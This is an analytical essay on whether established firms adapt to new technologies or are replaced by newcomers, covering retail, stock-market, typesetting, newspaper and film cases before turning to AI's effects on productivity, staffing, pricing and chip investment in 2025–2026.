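Adaptation and replacement can both occur in the same industry, and later researchers in this tradition gave more weight to changes inside organisations. Measuring how much of an industry's change comes from each requires data on the firms that closed as well as those that survived.

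### Old shops and new shops

In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring*, a study of American retailing, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used census records of individual shops from 1987 to 1997, when chains were spreading computerised stock control. They split the growth in sales per hour of work into the part from shops that stayed open and the part from openings and closures.

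Suppose a town has three shops with the same working hours, which sell $100, $100 and $70 of goods an hour. The average is $90. Ten years later the first still sells $100, the second sells $104, the third has closed, and a new shop of the same size sells $120. The average is now $108. If s is a shop's share of working hours, p its sales per hour and P the old average, the $18 rise has these parts:

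| Source of growth | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that stayed got better | s × change in p | $4 / 3 = $1.33 |
| A better shop opened | s × (p − P) | $30 / 3 = $10.00 |
| A worse shop closed | s × (P − p) | $20 / 3 = $6.67 |

Replacement accounts for 93 per cent of the growth in this town. The full method adds terms for staying shops that gain or lose share, and the result was similar for American retailing as a whole. Sales per hour rose by a little over 11 per cent in the decade, and openings and closures accounted for about 98 per cent of that rise. In comparable calculations for American factories, they accounted for only about a quarter to a third.

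This is strong evidence that old shops rarely became highly productive, but weaker evidence about firms. The largest productivity gap was between independent shops that closed and new shops opened by large national chains. If the owner of the first shop in the example also opened the $120 shop, the town's shops changed by selection, but the company succeeded by expanding. Chains such as Walmart used their existing methods in new shops, and each new shop counted as an entrant even though the company already existed.

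The method also credits new shops with everything they learned between opening and 1997, and it omits shops that both opened and closed between two censuses. Sales per hour overstate the productivity of large self-service stores, because customers do some of the work. The data end in 1997, when online shopping was tiny, so they show how retailers absorbed computers but not how they responded to the internet.

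### Old and new companies on the stock market

Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that the value of American listed companies fell from 113 per cent of GDP in 1968 to 45 per cent in 1974, stayed there for about ten years, and had reached 132 per cent by 1996. Companies that were already trading in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981.

Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, attribute both the fall and the recovery to the arrival of the microprocessor. By about 1973, they argue, investors realised that computers would make established companies' equipment and skills obsolete, so those companies' share prices fell. The companies that would bring in the new technology were still private or did not yet exist, so investors could not buy their shares. Microsoft, for example, did not list its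 shares until 1986.

Jovanovic gives several reasons to prefer this explanation to the usual one, the oil shock of 1973. Shares fell most in the industries that used information technology most, while shares in oil-intensive industries fell no more than others. Higher oil prices should also have reduced current profits more than later ones, which would have raised share prices relative to current earnings. Instead, the price of the S&P 500, an index of large companies, fell from 19.5 times earnings to 7.5 times in two years.

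However, the theory makes the strong assumption that investors foresaw the computer boom when personal computers were barely on sale. The inflation and slower productivity growth of the 1970s could each have lowered share prices too. More important for the question of whether firms adapted or were replaced, Hobijn and Jovanovic list resistance to computers by established companies as one of three assumptions behind their result, so their model can't prove that those companies resisted.

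The figure of less than a fifth is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the theory. If the market was worth about 45 per cent of GDP in 1981, the companies from 1968 were worth at most about 62 per cent of GDP in 1996, which was less than half the market. The economy had more than doubled in real terms since 1968, so by this rough calculation the old companies were together worth about as much in real terms as they had been then, after paying dividends for 28 years, and new companies accounted for nearly all the growth in the market's value.

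A newly listed firm may also have been in business for years. Walmart opened its first shop in 1962 and sold shares to the public in 1970, so it counts among the newcomers. Conversely, an old firm's factories may keep running after a rival buys it and its shares stop trading.

Large companies recovered as a group. From 1974 to 1982 the shares of small companies outperformed the S&P 500 nearly fourfold, but by 1990 the large ones had caught up. Jovanovic thinks the threat of takeover made large firms adapt, but also points out that the largest firms were now younger companies, such as Microsoft, Cisco and Dell. An index of large companies drops members that shrink and adds ones that have grown, so it can recover even if none of the companies that shrank do.

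Newer firms also replace older ones between technological revolutions. Companies that listed before 1935 lost about 2.2 per cent of their share of the market each year until the early 1970s, a rate that would halve it in 31 years. After 1974 the rate was 3.4 per cent, which would halve it in 20 years. A new technology seems to have sped up a replacement that was already under way, though this is one episode.

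### Complementary assets

Some established firms do survive, and one explanation is that they own complementary assets, such as the known names and suppliers of the older retailers that went online. David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when rivals can easily copy an invention, the profits go to whoever owns these assets. His main example is EMI, the British music and electronics company that brought the first medical CT scanner to market in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and General Electric was much better placed to provide them than EMI, which left the business within eight years.

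The same reasoning explains how a firm can survive a technology that it handles badly. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, followed the makers of typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing, through three radical changes of technology between 1886 and 1990. Established firms invested in the new machines, so lack of money does not explain why they often built worse ones than newcomers did.

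Typefaces protected the old firms. A newspaper that had printed its headlines for forty years in a face only Linotype owned would have to change its appearance to use a newcomer's machine, even a faster one. In an interview in UC Santa Barbara's *How Firms Adapt To Technology*, Tripsas describes the font libraries as a buffer that gave the old firms time to learn. Some of the fonts outlasted the machines. When Adobe needed professional typefaces for desktop publishing, it licensed them from Mergenthaler Linotype, whose library went back to the 1800s.

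This is better evidence than most studies of adaptation provide, because the same firms faced the problem several times and Tripsas could also observe the newcomers. But it covers only one industry, and the theory is easy to apply in hindsight, when everyone knows which assets kept their value. To be useful, it has to identify those assets beforehand. That was sometimes possible in the internet era, as with the record companies' copyrights.

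Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) consider the opposite situation, in which the new technology replaces incumbents' manufacturing, distribution and sales. They advise incumbents to cooperate with one another against the newcomers. Schibsted's partners in Finn and the American owners of Cars.com did this, though neither site saved the newspapers' own business.

### Old routines

Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, studied why newspapers that spent heavily on the web often got little from it. In a 2005 article, Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what a firm invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses the investment. Newspapers that saw the web as a threat overcame resource rigidity and put money into websites. But frightened managers also tightened control and fell back on what they knew, so many sites republished the printed paper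 and sold advertising the way the paper did.

Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed one newspaper's response to digital publishing over time and concluded that a company can treat the web as both a threat and an opportunity if it sets up a separate unit. The head office sees a threat and is worried enough to fund the unit, which sees an opportunity and is free to look for business the paper never had.

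The evidence that a separate unit helps is thin, because we can't know how a single newspaper would have done without one. The 2005 findings rest on more cases, but ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* describes a later replication whose researchers thought the original had several limitations. Finn fits the advice, but Barnes & Noble listed its website as a separate company in 1999, still lost to Amazon and bought the site back in 2004. Gilbert later ran the *Deseret News* in Salt Lake City and moved its websites into a separate company, and the paper still stopped printing daily at the end of 2020. A separate unit may help a firm find new business, but it doesn't bring customers back to the old business.

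### Christensen's theory of disruption

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by Clayton Christensen, gives the best-known explanation of why good firms fail. Christensen began by studying makers of computer disk drives. In his account, established firms improve their products every year for their best customers, until the products do more than most people need. A newcomer then sells something cheaper and simpler to customers the established firms don't much want. The established firms could make it too, but it looks unprofitable beside their main business, so they don't. The newcomer's product keeps improving, and by the time it is good enough for everybody, it is too late for the established firms to respond.

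King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, checked this against 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel. They interviewed about 80 experts on the industries concerned and did not mention disruption until the end of each interview. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the number of cases that fitted each part of the theory:

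| Part of the theory | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four parts were unrelated, four or five cases would fit all of them by chance, so seven is little evidence that each part leads to the next. The second part is the weakest. When asked whether surgery had become better than patients needed, a health care expert wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death".

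Digitopoly's review points out that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. A looser version, in which managers tend to dismiss cheap products, would fit more cases, and King and Baatartogtokh still consider it a useful warning. The experts also knew how each case had turned out. But the sample should have favoured Christensen, because he and Michael Raynor had picked the 77 examples to illustrate the theory. King and Baatartogtokh acknowledge in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that this makes the sample unrepresentative.

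Established firms survived in 29 of the 77 cases, even though the cases were chosen to illustrate their failure. In 30 cases, the experts thought the established firms could not have responded at all. One pointed out that an ordinary airline could copy a low-cost rival only with different aircraft, staff, airports and gates. In those cases, better managers would not have helped much, and closing or shrinking slowly may have been the best choice.

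*The Other Disruption* (2017) offers a different explanation, based on product design. In its account, the iPhone forced phone makers to redesign their production from the ground up, which newer entrants such as Samsung could do more easily because they weren't tied to an old model. But Samsung had been selling mobile phones since the late 1980s, nearly twenty years before the iPhone. Whether its case shows replacement or adaptation therefore depends on whether it counts as an entrant or an incumbent.

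### More newcomers, more winners

King and Baatartogtokh also suggest why newcomers would win most new markets even if they were no better than established firms. They think that in at least 30 per cent of the cases, a change such as motorways or the internet prompted hundreds or thousands of firms to rush in with different ideas.

Suppose 10 established companies and 990 start-ups enter online retailing. Each start-up has a 1 per cent chance of building a very large business, and each established company has a 5 per cent chance. On average, 9.9 start-ups and 0.5 established companies will succeed. A list of the internet's biggest companies would then consist almost entirely of newcomers, and a reader might conclude that established companies can't adapt, even though each one was five times as likely to succeed as a start-up.

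### Kodak and Fujifilm

Kodak and Fujifilm are the most common example used to teach adaptation. Both earned most of their profit from photography in 2000. World demand for colour film peaked around then and fell by more than 90 per cent in ten years. Kodak went bankrupt in January 2012, while Fujifilm grew much larger.

Kodak and Fujifilm lost their market because people stopped buying film, whereas the cotton mills and the ten-person firm became able to produce far more. A family that used ten rolls a year at $12 each, including developing, would save $120 a year once it had a digital camera, because another picture cost nothing. If Kodak had halved its costs and its price, the family would still have saved $60 a year by staying digital. A mill with better looms could hope that cheaper cloth would find new uses, but no plausible price would have brought film back. The two companies are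 therefore a good test of whether a firm can move its skills elsewhere, but a poor guide to what it should do with spare capacity.

Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, although Kodak is popularly remembered for ignoring digital photography while Fujifilm embraced it. Tripsas notes that Kodak and Polaroid held some of the most cited patents in the field. In the UC Santa Barbara interview, Tripsas blames managers' beliefs about how to make money. Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and earned its profit on film, and it held back a digital camera until the device could produce instant prints, which most people no longer wanted.

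Kodak, however, did sell digital cameras, and by 2005 it led the American market, though it had reportedly lost about $60 on each camera in 2001. Willy Shih, whom King and Baatartogtokh quote, argues that a switch from analogue to digital makes an old firm's knowledge irrelevant and lets in many competitors. Shih once ran Kodak's consumer digital business and has reason to defend its record, but later events support his argument. Makers shipped about 121 million digital cameras in 2010 and fewer than 9 million in 2020, because people took photos with their phones instead. Even a perfect move into digital cameras would have given Kodak perhaps another ten years.

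King and Baatartogtokh attribute Fujifilm's survival to coatings, cosmetics and document processing, which drew on its knowledge of chemicals and information technology. It made the films that go into flat screens, for example. They call the story that cameras saved the company a myth and say its cameras barely covered their running costs, though its Instax instant cameras have since become very profitable. Fujifilm also bought much of its new business. In 2001 it took majority control of Fuji Xerox, a copier company it had co-founded in 1962, and in 2008 it bought a drug maker. It used money earned from film, much as Buffett bought an insurer with cash from the mills.

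Kodak also diversified, but it reversed course before film collapsed. It bought a drug company for about $5 billion in 1988 and sold it in pieces in 1994. That same year, it spun off its chemical business to shareholders as Eastman Chemical, which had $9.4 billion in revenue in 2024, about nine times Kodak's.

The comparison looks different with the other large makers of film included:

| Company | What happened to its consumer film | What became of the company |
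|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | Shrank to a tiny part of sales | Health care, materials, office equipment, cameras |
| Konica | Merged with Minolta in 2003 and announced its exit from film in 2006 | Office printers |
| Agfa-Gevaert | Sold in 2004 to a new firm that went bankrupt in 2005 | Medical imaging and printing |
| Kodak | Survived bankruptcy, with consumer sales under a new owner | A small printing, film and chemicals company |
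| Polaroid | Bankrupt in 2001 and again in 2008 | A brand that new owners have used |

The three companies that lasted without going bankrupt all already had or bought other large businesses, and two of them left film completely. The case supports Teece's point about assets that are useful elsewhere, but gives little support to the advice that a firm should use the new technology to fight for its old market. However, five companies is a small sample, and Fujifilm and Konica may also have benefited from Japanese shareholders and banks that were willing to wait.

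### How lists of cases mislead

Survivorship bias means drawing lessons from firms that lasted and ignoring similar firms that did not. It misleads most when a strategy is risky. Suppose 100 firms face a shrinking market. Fifty move into a new market, where 10 do very well and 40 close. The other 50 stay, and 15 survive as small, dull businesses while 35 close. A journalist who writes about the ten most successful firms will find that every one of them moved, even though moving lowered a firm's chance of survival from 30 to 20 per cent.

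*Small firm survival and growth strategies in a disrupted declining industry* examines how Australian printing firms were surviving digital competition, using 14 firms that industry experts had named as exemplary innovators. This is a reasonable way to describe what successful printers do, but it can't show that innovation kept them open, because all 14 had innovated and were still in business.

Christensen's list has the opposite bias. He started with the failure of great firms and collected examples of it, so a manager who read only those examples would think established companies nearly always fail. A list that somebody drew up before the outcome was known helps correct both biases. Examples include census records of shops, the requests sent to one venture fund, and the daily newspapers that existed before Craigslist arrived. Adding more cases from the same source to either kind of list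 doesn't help.

### Which reading fits the internet era

The internet put fewer firms out of business than is often assumed. About half of the dot-coms and nearly all the newspapers that competed with Craigslist were still open years later. But this is only weak evidence that firms adapted, since most of the newspapers survived by cutting costs. Few firms moved into a large new market, as Schibsted and Amazon did.

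Replacement describes what happened better than adaptation if the question is who got the business. Classified advertising and airline bookings moved largely to firms that began on the internet, and the old firms that remained shared what was left. The main exceptions, such as the record companies and, for a time, retailers with shops or catalogues, had something that newcomers could not easily get.

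The market as a whole gained through replacement, and only some companies gained by adapting, so owners' returns depended on what they held. Jovanovic predicted in June 2000, shortly after the dot-com crash began, that the surviving internet companies would far more than make up for the losers, as companies that listed in the 1920s had done. Amazon alone was worth more than $2 trillion at the end of 2024, so an investor who had bought shares in many companies and held them could do well. Someone who owned only one local newspaper company or one typical dot-com could not expect to.

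The pattern may also be specific to its period. Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to* reports that business scholars have begun to ask why start-ups no longer displace large firms, and one suggested reason is that large firms spend on software themselves. If so, either large firms learned from the internet era, or the survivors had always been good at software.

A company's survival often didn't protect its workers' jobs. Fujifilm cut thousands of jobs in photography while its other divisions grew. A brand could also outlast the company that created it. Polaroid's name is on cameras again, but the new company began in 2008, when a small group tried to save the last Polaroid film factory, in the Netherlands, after the old owner had decided to close it.

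## What are firms doing with the capacity AI has given them?

Some of the largest measured gains from AI come from the companies that make it. Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

That is a gain in capacity, and the gain in value may be far smaller. Before AI, a company wrote only the code that was worth an engineer's time. Suppose a change to a program took $900 of an engineer's time and was worth $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to $20, changes worth $30 are worth making too. For the same $900, the engineer can make the old change and 44 new ones worth $30 each. That is 45 times as much code, but the value of the work rises only from $1,000 to $2,320.

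Researchers have measured smaller gains at firms that only use AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that they solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average with an AI assistant. The assistant dated from 2020 and 2021, so a current one would probably produce a larger gain.

### Revenue per employee at large companies

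Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared seven technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the rest of the S&P 500 in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* (24 October 2026). Since 2022, revenue per employee has risen from about $550,000 to almost $800,000 at the seven but stayed flat at the others. Profit margins show the same split, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026).

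The seven are a poor guide to what AI does for its users, because several of them sell it. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $130 billion two years later, while its staff grew from about 26,000 to 36,000. Most of the revenue growth came from selling chips to companies building AI. Investors also began grouping the seven in 2023 because their shares had done so well, so the comparison uses companies chosen for their success.

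The flat line for the other companies is hard to interpret because Slok's two measures can stay the same while output per worker and total profit change. The ten-person firm began with revenue of $10,000 per worker and a profit margin of 20 per cent. Both figures were the same after its rivals got the tool, its price halved and half its staff left, although output per worker had doubled and total profit had halved. Adjusting revenue for inflation would reveal the rise in output per worker only if the adjustment used the price of that firm's own service.

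Slok's figures are therefore good evidence that large firms outside technology, as a group, are not keeping much of any gain, but weak evidence that AI has not raised output. Slok believes both claims. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes him as writing that mainstream companies are starting to treat spending on tokens, the units of text AI sellers charge for, as a cost that reduces margins. He also argues that business depends mostly on judgement, which AI does not supply.

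In July he had put more emphasis on delay. Fortune (2026) reported his view that regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes would slow gains outside technology, and that the stock market had priced in those gains too early. In the Goldman Sachs study of computers, gains were also slow to come, with the first clear ones appearing after eight years.

Margins also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Slok (2026) noted in August, in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, that health care margins had halved since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

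### Studies that find gains

A survey of 734 American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, found small gains at the end of 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked how much of any change in output, revenue and staffing was due to AI. The executives chose from ranges, which the researchers converted to averages. Large firms are those with at least 500 workers:

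| Change due to AI | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 2025 | +1.7% | +2.1% |
| Revenue, 2025 | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Employment, 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Revenue, expected for 2026 | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Employment, expected for 2026 | +0.1% | –0.7% |

Revenue per employee, calculated from answers like these, rose by about 0.6 per cent in 2025. AI may still have been worth the money. A firm with revenue of $200,000 per employee would gain $1,200 per employee, and the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions. But only part of the extra revenue is profit, and a gain that small would hardly show in a company's accounts.

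Surveyed executives thought output per worker had risen more than revenue. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap to revenue that has yet to arrive and to improvements in quality. Falling prices would produce the same gap, as would executives overestimating how much AI has helped, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) found much larger effects by comparing the same industry in different states. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's, so AI could affect the two differently. Johnston and Makridis scored each industry in each state by how much of its pre-pandemic work was exposed to AI, and followed output and jobs up to 2024. Output was 7 per cent higher for each standard deviation of exposure, roughly the gap between an ordinary case and a fairly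 exposed one. Employment rose by 4 per cent where AI is likely to need people working alongside it, and did not change significantly where AI can do the task alone.

The division of this gain between workers and owners is less certain. In an article about the study, Makridis and Johnston put the rise in output at roughly 10 per cent and in the total wage bill at 4.8 per cent. Since wages are about 60 per cent of output, workers received 0.6 × 4.8 / 10, or 29 per cent, of the extra output. Using the 7 per cent figure for output, they received 41 per cent. The rest went to the owners, who have to pay for equipment out of it. The article also gives a fall of five percentage points in the workers' share of output, but its numbers imply a fall from 60 to about 57 per cent.

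The timing is another reason for caution. Makridis and Johnston attribute the effects, which began in 2021, to early tools such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, but few companies were using such tools then. Something else that helped the same places, such as the spread of remote work, could explain part of the result. The two economists also find that the job gains came in states where workers change jobs often, and they think new firms created many of the new roles. If so, new firms got much of the gain, and a sector could do well while many of its established firms did not.

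The economist Chad Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, reviewed the evidence on whether AI has sped up productivity growth for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, in August 2026 and reached no conclusion. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 per cent in the 2010s, but the acceleration began when spending on AI was still small. Sectors that had adopted more AI contributed more to the acceleration, though the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It more than doubles if retailing, which uses little AI but whose productivity growth sped up a lot, is excluded. Syverson warns against dropping the one sector that doesn't fit.

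Workers' share of American output fell to 52.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The share had been falling since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause, though the decline would fit the claim that owners are keeping the gains from AI.

### Staff cuts

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But Block had more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so some of the cut probably reversed earlier hiring. TechSpot reported that the cable company Comcast was planning layoffs in October so that AI agents could take over customer service. Comcast had just lost 144,000 broadband customers in a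 quarter, which would also reduce the number of service staff it needed.

The Swedish lender Klarna greatly increased its revenue per employee between 2022 and late 2025. Its revenue doubled while its staff fell from about 5,500 to 2,900, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Klarna credited AI with much of this, but in 2025 it began hiring people for customer service again because quality had suffered. It still lost $95 million in the third quarter of 2025, partly because it had to set aside more money for bad loans as its lending grew.

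Across the economy, staff cuts are still small. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to reduce American employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 per cent. Half of them said that AI would not replace any roles at their company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job losses in payroll records up to June 2026. However, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Firms can create this gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

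### More output

Other firms have used AI to do work they could not afford before. Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, said in August 2024 that AI had created or improved 850 million pieces of data in the company's product catalogue, and that the work would otherwise have taken nearly 100 times as many people. Walmart doesn't sell its catalogue, so the benefit depends on whether better descriptions make customers buy more. Rivals can improve their descriptions in the same way.

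Duolingo, a language-learning app, does sell what it made with AI. In April 2025 it launched 148 courses, more than doubling its range. It had made them in about a year, whereas its first 100 took about 12 years. But most of the new courses taught popular languages to people who speak less common ones, and the number of people who want to learn a language did not double. In November 2025 Duolingo's shares fell by about a quarter in a day after the company said it would put user growth ahead of making money from users.

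### New products

Software companies have mostly tried to sell AI as a new product, and Salesforce has also cut staff. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells the same technology to customers as Agentforce, which launched in October 2024. A year later, Agentforce was bringing in about $500 million a year, which was growing quickly but was little more than 1 per cent of the company's revenue.

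Microsoft had sold 15 million subscriptions to its workplace AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, by January 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of the 450 million people whose employers pay for its office software. Microsoft already had the sales network and customer base that a new firm would have to build, much as retailers with shops did when they went online.

The survey of executives gives some support to this response. Firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers reported larger productivity gains, while cutting labour costs was not reliably linked to larger gains, except to some extent at large firms. However, the survey measured productivity by revenue, which tends to favour raising sales over saving money.

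### Lower prices

Few firms announce that they are passing on savings from AI, but some customers have demanded them. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting networks, pressed its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, for a lower fee, arguing that AI should make the audit cheaper. KPMG's own audit clients can make the same argument. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the fee for KPMG's international body had fallen 14 per cent, from $416,000 to $357,000.

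The pressure to cut prices is strongest in IT services, where companies such as Accenture, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) write and maintain software for other businesses. Large customers have long written yearly price cuts into these contracts, and AI gives them a reason to ask for larger ones. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, has told analysts that the company shares part of its AI gains with clients.

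The type of contract determines who benefits first. Suppose a supplier provides 100 engineers, each of whom costs it $35,000 a year, and charges $50,000 for each. Then AI lets 75 engineers do the same work:

| Contract | Customer pays | Supplier's cost | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5.00m | $3.50m | $1.50m |
| Fixed price, until renewal | $5.00m | $2.63m | $2.38m |
| Customer gets half the cost saving | $4.56m | $2.63m | $1.94m |
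| Customer gets all the cost saving | $4.13m | $2.63m | $1.50m |
| Customer pays per engineer | $3.75m | $2.63m | $1.13m |

If a supplier is paid per engineer and becomes productive enough to do the same work with a quarter fewer engineers, it loses a quarter of its profit, although its margin stays at 30 per cent. It can recover that profit only by winning more work. In February 2025 the chief executive of HCLTech, C. Vijayakumar, said he had challenged his teams to deliver twice the revenue with half the people, which would require customers to pay for something other than hours. That year Globant, a smaller supplier, began selling subscriptions priced by the amount of AI processing instead of the number of engineers.

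TCS announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its staff, but its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason. Accenture's revenue still grew by 7 per cent, to $69.7 billion, in the year to August 2025. AI projects made up $5.9 billion, or about 7 per cent, of its new contracts. These figures are more than a year old, and customers renegotiate long contracts only when they come up for renewal, so a fall in prices could take several years to show.

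Many companies that sell software by subscription charge for each user, so they lose revenue when customers replace staff with AI. If a customer pays Salesforce $175 a month for each of 100 support workers and then dismisses half of them, Salesforce loses $8,750 a month. Agentforce, its AI agent product, launched at $2 per conversation, so Salesforce would need 4,375 AI conversations a month to replace that revenue. That is not many for the work of 50 people. The risk is that rivals charge less. Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents for each customer question that its AI agent resolves.

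So far the large software companies have raised prices. Salesforce increased many of its list prices by an average of 6 per cent in August 2025, and Microsoft announced increases in its office software for July 2026, citing new AI and security features. Switching to another supplier would be expensive for their customers, who would have to move years of records and retrain staff. IT services firms mostly lack this protection.

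Investors have worried more than analysts. Shares in software, legal publishing and Indian IT services companies fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal and other office work. Yet in August, analysts expected both revenue and operating earnings to fall over the next two years at only 10 of the more than 200 listed software and white-collar services companies that Apollo tracks. Slok (2026), in *Markets May Still Be Underestimating AI Disruption*, considers this number remarkably low. He thinks AI has so far done little for the firms that buy it, but may harm firms that sell software and office work more than analysts expect. Both could be true if customers can do the work cheaply themselves.

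### Why firms automate even when it lowers their combined profit

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, adds an effect that the ten-person firm example leaves out. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces spending on every firm's products, including its own.

In the model, N identical firms each decide what share of their tasks, α, to automate. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of AI. Each displaced worker then spends less on the industry's products, and the total loss of sales is ℓ. Because the firms share the market equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. Automation also gets harder as it goes on, at a rate k, so each firm stops when the next task would cost more than it saves. Acting separately, the firms choose

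α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

but together they would earn most at

α = (s − ℓ) / k

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms. In dollars, suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so s is $70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. The difficulty of fitting AI into the work adds nothing for the first task and rises steadily to $100 for the last, so k is $100. Each firm counts only $5 of the $35 as its own loss:

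| Situation | Share of tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven hold back | 35% | +$6.13 |
| All seven suit themselves | 65% | +$1.63 |
| One holds back, six do not | 35% (the one) | –$2.88 (the one) |

The firm that holds back still loses sales because of the other six, and it saves less than they do. An agreement among the firms would not last, since each would earn more by breaking it. More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss it causes. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes others, which is $30 in this example. A tax on profits would not work, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax.

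In an extension of the model where AI also raises output, the gains in market share cancel out once every firm uses it. Suppose customers spend $700 in total and seven firms each make 100 units, so the price is $1 and each firm earns $100. If one firm uses AI to make 130 units, it sells 130 of the 730 units and earns about $125. Once all seven make 130, the price falls to 77 cents and each firm earns $100 again. The same thing happened to Berkshire's cotton mills when competitors also bought better looms.

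For a single industry, lost spending is the less convincing part of the argument. Software engineers do not spend half their income on software, and a bank's former staff buy very little of what the bank sells. With a realistic share for one industry, ℓ would be close to zero and firms would automate about as much as is best for them jointly. The assumption is more reasonable for the whole economy, but payroll records show no widespread job losses there yet. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, firms in the model automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of pay.

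### The companies that sell AI

Many firms that use AI are still waiting for a return, but the companies that sell it already have large revenues. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). Global Crossing and 360networks never had demand on that scale.

However, AI revenue is small compared with the roughly $700 billion that companies were likely to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, and it does not measure profit. The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of such investment could face write-downs by the end of 2030, according to TechSpot. But the Goldman Sachs economist Jan Hatzius expects the investment to raise productivity and profits.

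Slok writes that companies backed by venture capital are spending more and more on tokens while mainstream companies pull back. Some of AI companies' revenue may therefore come from young firms that are spending their investors' money rather than their own earnings, as many dot-coms did.

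## Where does the comparison between AI and earlier technologies break down?

AI differs from the earlier cases in some respects. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic already earn revenue that the fibre carriers could only forecast. Some features of AI could leave the firms that use it worse off than the precedents suggest, while others could leave them better off.

### Cheap capacity after a bust

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that AI may not leave society with the lasting benefits that earlier investment booms did. Railways, power stations and fibre ruined many investors but lasted for decades, so other people went on using them cheaply. Kshirsagar writes that AI chips last only one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and better ones soon appear. After a crash,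 a data centre full of two-year-old chips would be nearly worthless.

The rental market in 2026 is inconsistent with such a short lifespan for AI chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has signed a contract into 2029 for A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, which sells data on this market, finds that customers were renting 90 per cent of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74 per cent in March, although the rental price had risen by 20 per cent. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud service retired one older chip after nine years, and that an American supercomputing centre had to replace fewer than 1 per cent of its A100s a year.

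But all of this evidence comes from a shortage, while Kshirsagar's claim is about a glut. Suppose an old chip uses 10 cents of electricity to produce a million tokens and a new one uses 4 cents. At a price of 30 cents, both make money. If a bust cuts the price to 7 cents, the owner of the old chip switches it off. Empty conduit did not have this problem, because owners could run newer cable through it.

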